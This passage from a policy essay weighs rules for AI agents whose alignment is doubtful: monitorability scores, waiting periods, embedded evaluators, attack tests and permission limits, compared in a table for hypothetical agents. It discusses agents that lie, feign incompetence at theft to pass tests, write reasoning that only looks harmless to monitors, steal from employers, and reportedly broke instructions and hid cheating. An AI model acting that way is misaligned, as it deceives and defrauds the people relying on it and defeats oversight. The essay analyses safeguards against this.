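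The other half of the clause needs a measure of monitorability. Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three types of test and a metric in *Monitoring Monitorability*, but warn that monitorability may be fragile when developers change training methods or build larger systems. A simple score could multiply the share of bad runs a monitor catches by the share of good runs it clears, so a monitor that flagged everything would score zero. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* also suggests estimating how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without writing it down.

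The proposal isn't yet a complete rule. It has no means of enforcement, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it also doesn't say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance. Even a complete version wouldn't restrict a model that lies constantly but stays within the limit.

### Waiting periods and evaluators for every frontier model

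Some duties could apply whatever the tests find. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation on the same day as Altman and Brockman's post. As Common Dreams summarises them, the law would require:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally;
- independent safety testing, with government authority to block unsafe models;
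- outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's;
- possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successors;
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further.

The wait and the evaluators are the parts that depend least on test results:

*For 60 days after training a frontier model, a developer may not use it to help build a successor, and outside evaluators must have an employee's access throughout.*

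Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, says Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and would let a qualified agency extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait that exempts safety work. It also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

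A fixed wait is attractive because a model can't shorten it by behaving well in tests, and a developer can't avoid it by not looking for problems. How much it slows development depends on how long each model generation takes. If a company needs 120 days to get from one model to the next and adds the whole wait to that, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 12%, a 60-day wait by 50% and a 90-day wait by 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the previous model. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

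The most likely failure is that the time passes and nobody learns much. Sixty more days of tests that B recognises as tests won't show why it lied. Evaluators could learn more by looking at how the company trained B. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants evaluators to help assess training processes as well as finished models. But Zvi thinks companies haven't given the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

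The wait also targets AI research. B can't program, so it could go on sale the day its training ended. To cover B, a drafter would need a different wait, such as 60 days of supervised work for customers before the agent may pay anyone on its own.

### Training to the test, and reasons not to look

Developers would train their agents to pass any test that a law named, which is a serious objection to a pass mark. Writing the tests after training only partly solves this problem. Reversing the burden of proof works better, because the testers order the agent to steal and see whether the safeguards stop it. Training the agent to seem honest wouldn't help it pass, and training it to be genuinely bad at theft would be an improvement. However, an agent that only pretended to be bad at theft would still defeat the test.

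A monitorability condition would give developers an incentive to train models to write reasoning that only looks harmless. The regulator should therefore count the sabotage that monitors catch and require developers to hide the reasoning from the graders that assign rewards, as OpenAI already recommends in its guidelines.

People also object that a rule that punishes developers for finding problems discourages them from looking. Suppose an extra audit has a 30% chance of finding deception, which would trigger a suspension costing the developer €20 million. The audit would then cost the developer an expected €6 million plus the auditor's fee, while skipping it would cost nothing.

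The scale of permissions largely reverses this. At first, a person must approve everything an unaudited agent does, so the developer has to audit the agent to get it more access, and a bad result just leaves its permissions unchanged. The problem returns once the agent has wide access, because a bad result could then reduce it. At that point, evaluators could work inside the company and report what they see, so the developer would no longer choose whether to look for problems.

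### False alarms, and what officials can judge

A false alarm costs far more if the rule suspends an AI system than if it limits the system's access. Suppose a well-aligned assistant saves each of 10,000 customers €100 a day. Suspending it for 60 days would cost them €60 million. If they kept using it but each spent €5 a day on approving its payments, the false alarm would cost €3 million. Because tests of an AI's aims will produce many false alarms, doubt alone should normally trigger an approval requirement, and a suspension should require observed and repeated deception.

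In mid-June 2026, the American government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model over its hacking ability rather than its alignment. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by blocking all users. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company adjusted its safeguards. Mint complains that officials seemed to make up the rules as they went along. A written clause that includes conditions for lifting the restrictions would at least avoid that.

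Another objection is that officials can't judge what a model aims at. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, doubts that a single licensing body could handle such a wide range of risks or resist political pressure, and would have private firms do much of the checking. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

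Most of the designs don't require officials to have a theory of the agent's aims. Officials can check whether a person approved a payment, whether 60 days have passed or whether a monitor stopped 200 false payments. They still need judgement to decide whether a risk is acceptable or an explanation is good enough. Private reviewers could help, provided the developer can't choose the one most likely to agree with it.

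A rule triggered by doubts about alignment also doesn't require anyone to believe that an AI system has a will. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, and prefers to discuss capabilities. But it also says that the agents broke instructions and covered up cheating, and a rule about deception can apply to that conduct.

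### Why perfect aims might not be enough

In the OpenAI post, Altman and Brockman argue the opposite, that capability would need limits even if nobody doubted a model's alignment.

Suppose a company owner hires a perfectly loyal bookkeeper who is far cleverer than he is. She proposes a restructuring that he can't follow, and he signs. She is doing what she thinks he wants, but if he described his wishes badly, he won't notice until it is too late to undo the restructuring. After a few years, he still owns the company but no longer makes any real decisions.

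The argument is much weaker if "perfectly aligned" means that the bookkeeper would see the danger, explain her plans in terms he understood and refuse to go further than he could follow. But people could only confirm that a model had such aims by checking its work, and they couldn't check what they didn't understand, so a capability limit protects them if they are wrong about the aims.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a stricter limit. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, with no exception for good aims. Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

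This is a good argument for limiting capability, but it doesn't justify having only that limit. An ordinary office agent far below any capability limit now under discussion can still steal from its employer.

### Which designs catch B

The table assumes that each design applies to any agent with access to payments, except for the last two, which follow the November proposals.

| Design | A | B | C | The clean twins |
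|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Held until retraining works | Held on its present record, but might pass a new test | Same as B | Released after enough clean runs |
| Reversed burden of proof | Works alone once ordinary safeguards hold | Works alone only if safeguards withstand its best attempts | Same as B | Same standard as A and B |
| Access limit | A person approves its payments | Same as A | Same as A | Can earn wider access through testing |
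| Stop until someone finds the cause | Suspended, probably for weeks | Suspended, perhaps until the time limit | Same as B | Not affected |
| Monitorability condition | Not affected below the limit | Not affected below the limit | Not affected below the limit | Not affected below the limit |
| Waiting period for AI research | Sale not delayed | Sale not delayed | Sale not delayed | Sale not delayed |

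The waiting period alone would not catch B, but Amodei's wider plan might, because testers with the power to block a release could object to B's lies.

Reversing the burden of proof and limiting access work best together. At first, a person would approve the agent's payments, and the developer would earn it wider permissions by showing that safeguards hold even when the agent is trying to beat them. If the agent repeatedly deceived people and nobody could explain why, its payments would need approval again, or it would be stopped if people couldn't supervise it properly. B couldn't pay anyone on its own until its safeguards had held against its attempts to beat them. A sound assistant could work from the first day, though a person would have to approve some of its payments.

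B's clean twin would have to pass the same attack test as B before gaining the widest access. This requirement is too strict if the twin is sound, but its developer can't show that it's sound. A's clean twin should pass easily, because an agent with poor stealth is unlikely to get much past a decent monitor.

The rule would cover Agent C because the trigger is the agent's access to money, not its training computation or its developer's revenue. The attack test might cost more than a small firm can afford, but C could continue to operate with approvals in the meantime. Enforcement would be harder because regulators may not know that C exists. Amodei would leave existing liability in place, but a firm with revenue of a few million dollars couldn't compensate many customers. A drafter could therefore also require banks and payment companies to see evidence of the agent's permission level before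 letting it make payments on its own.
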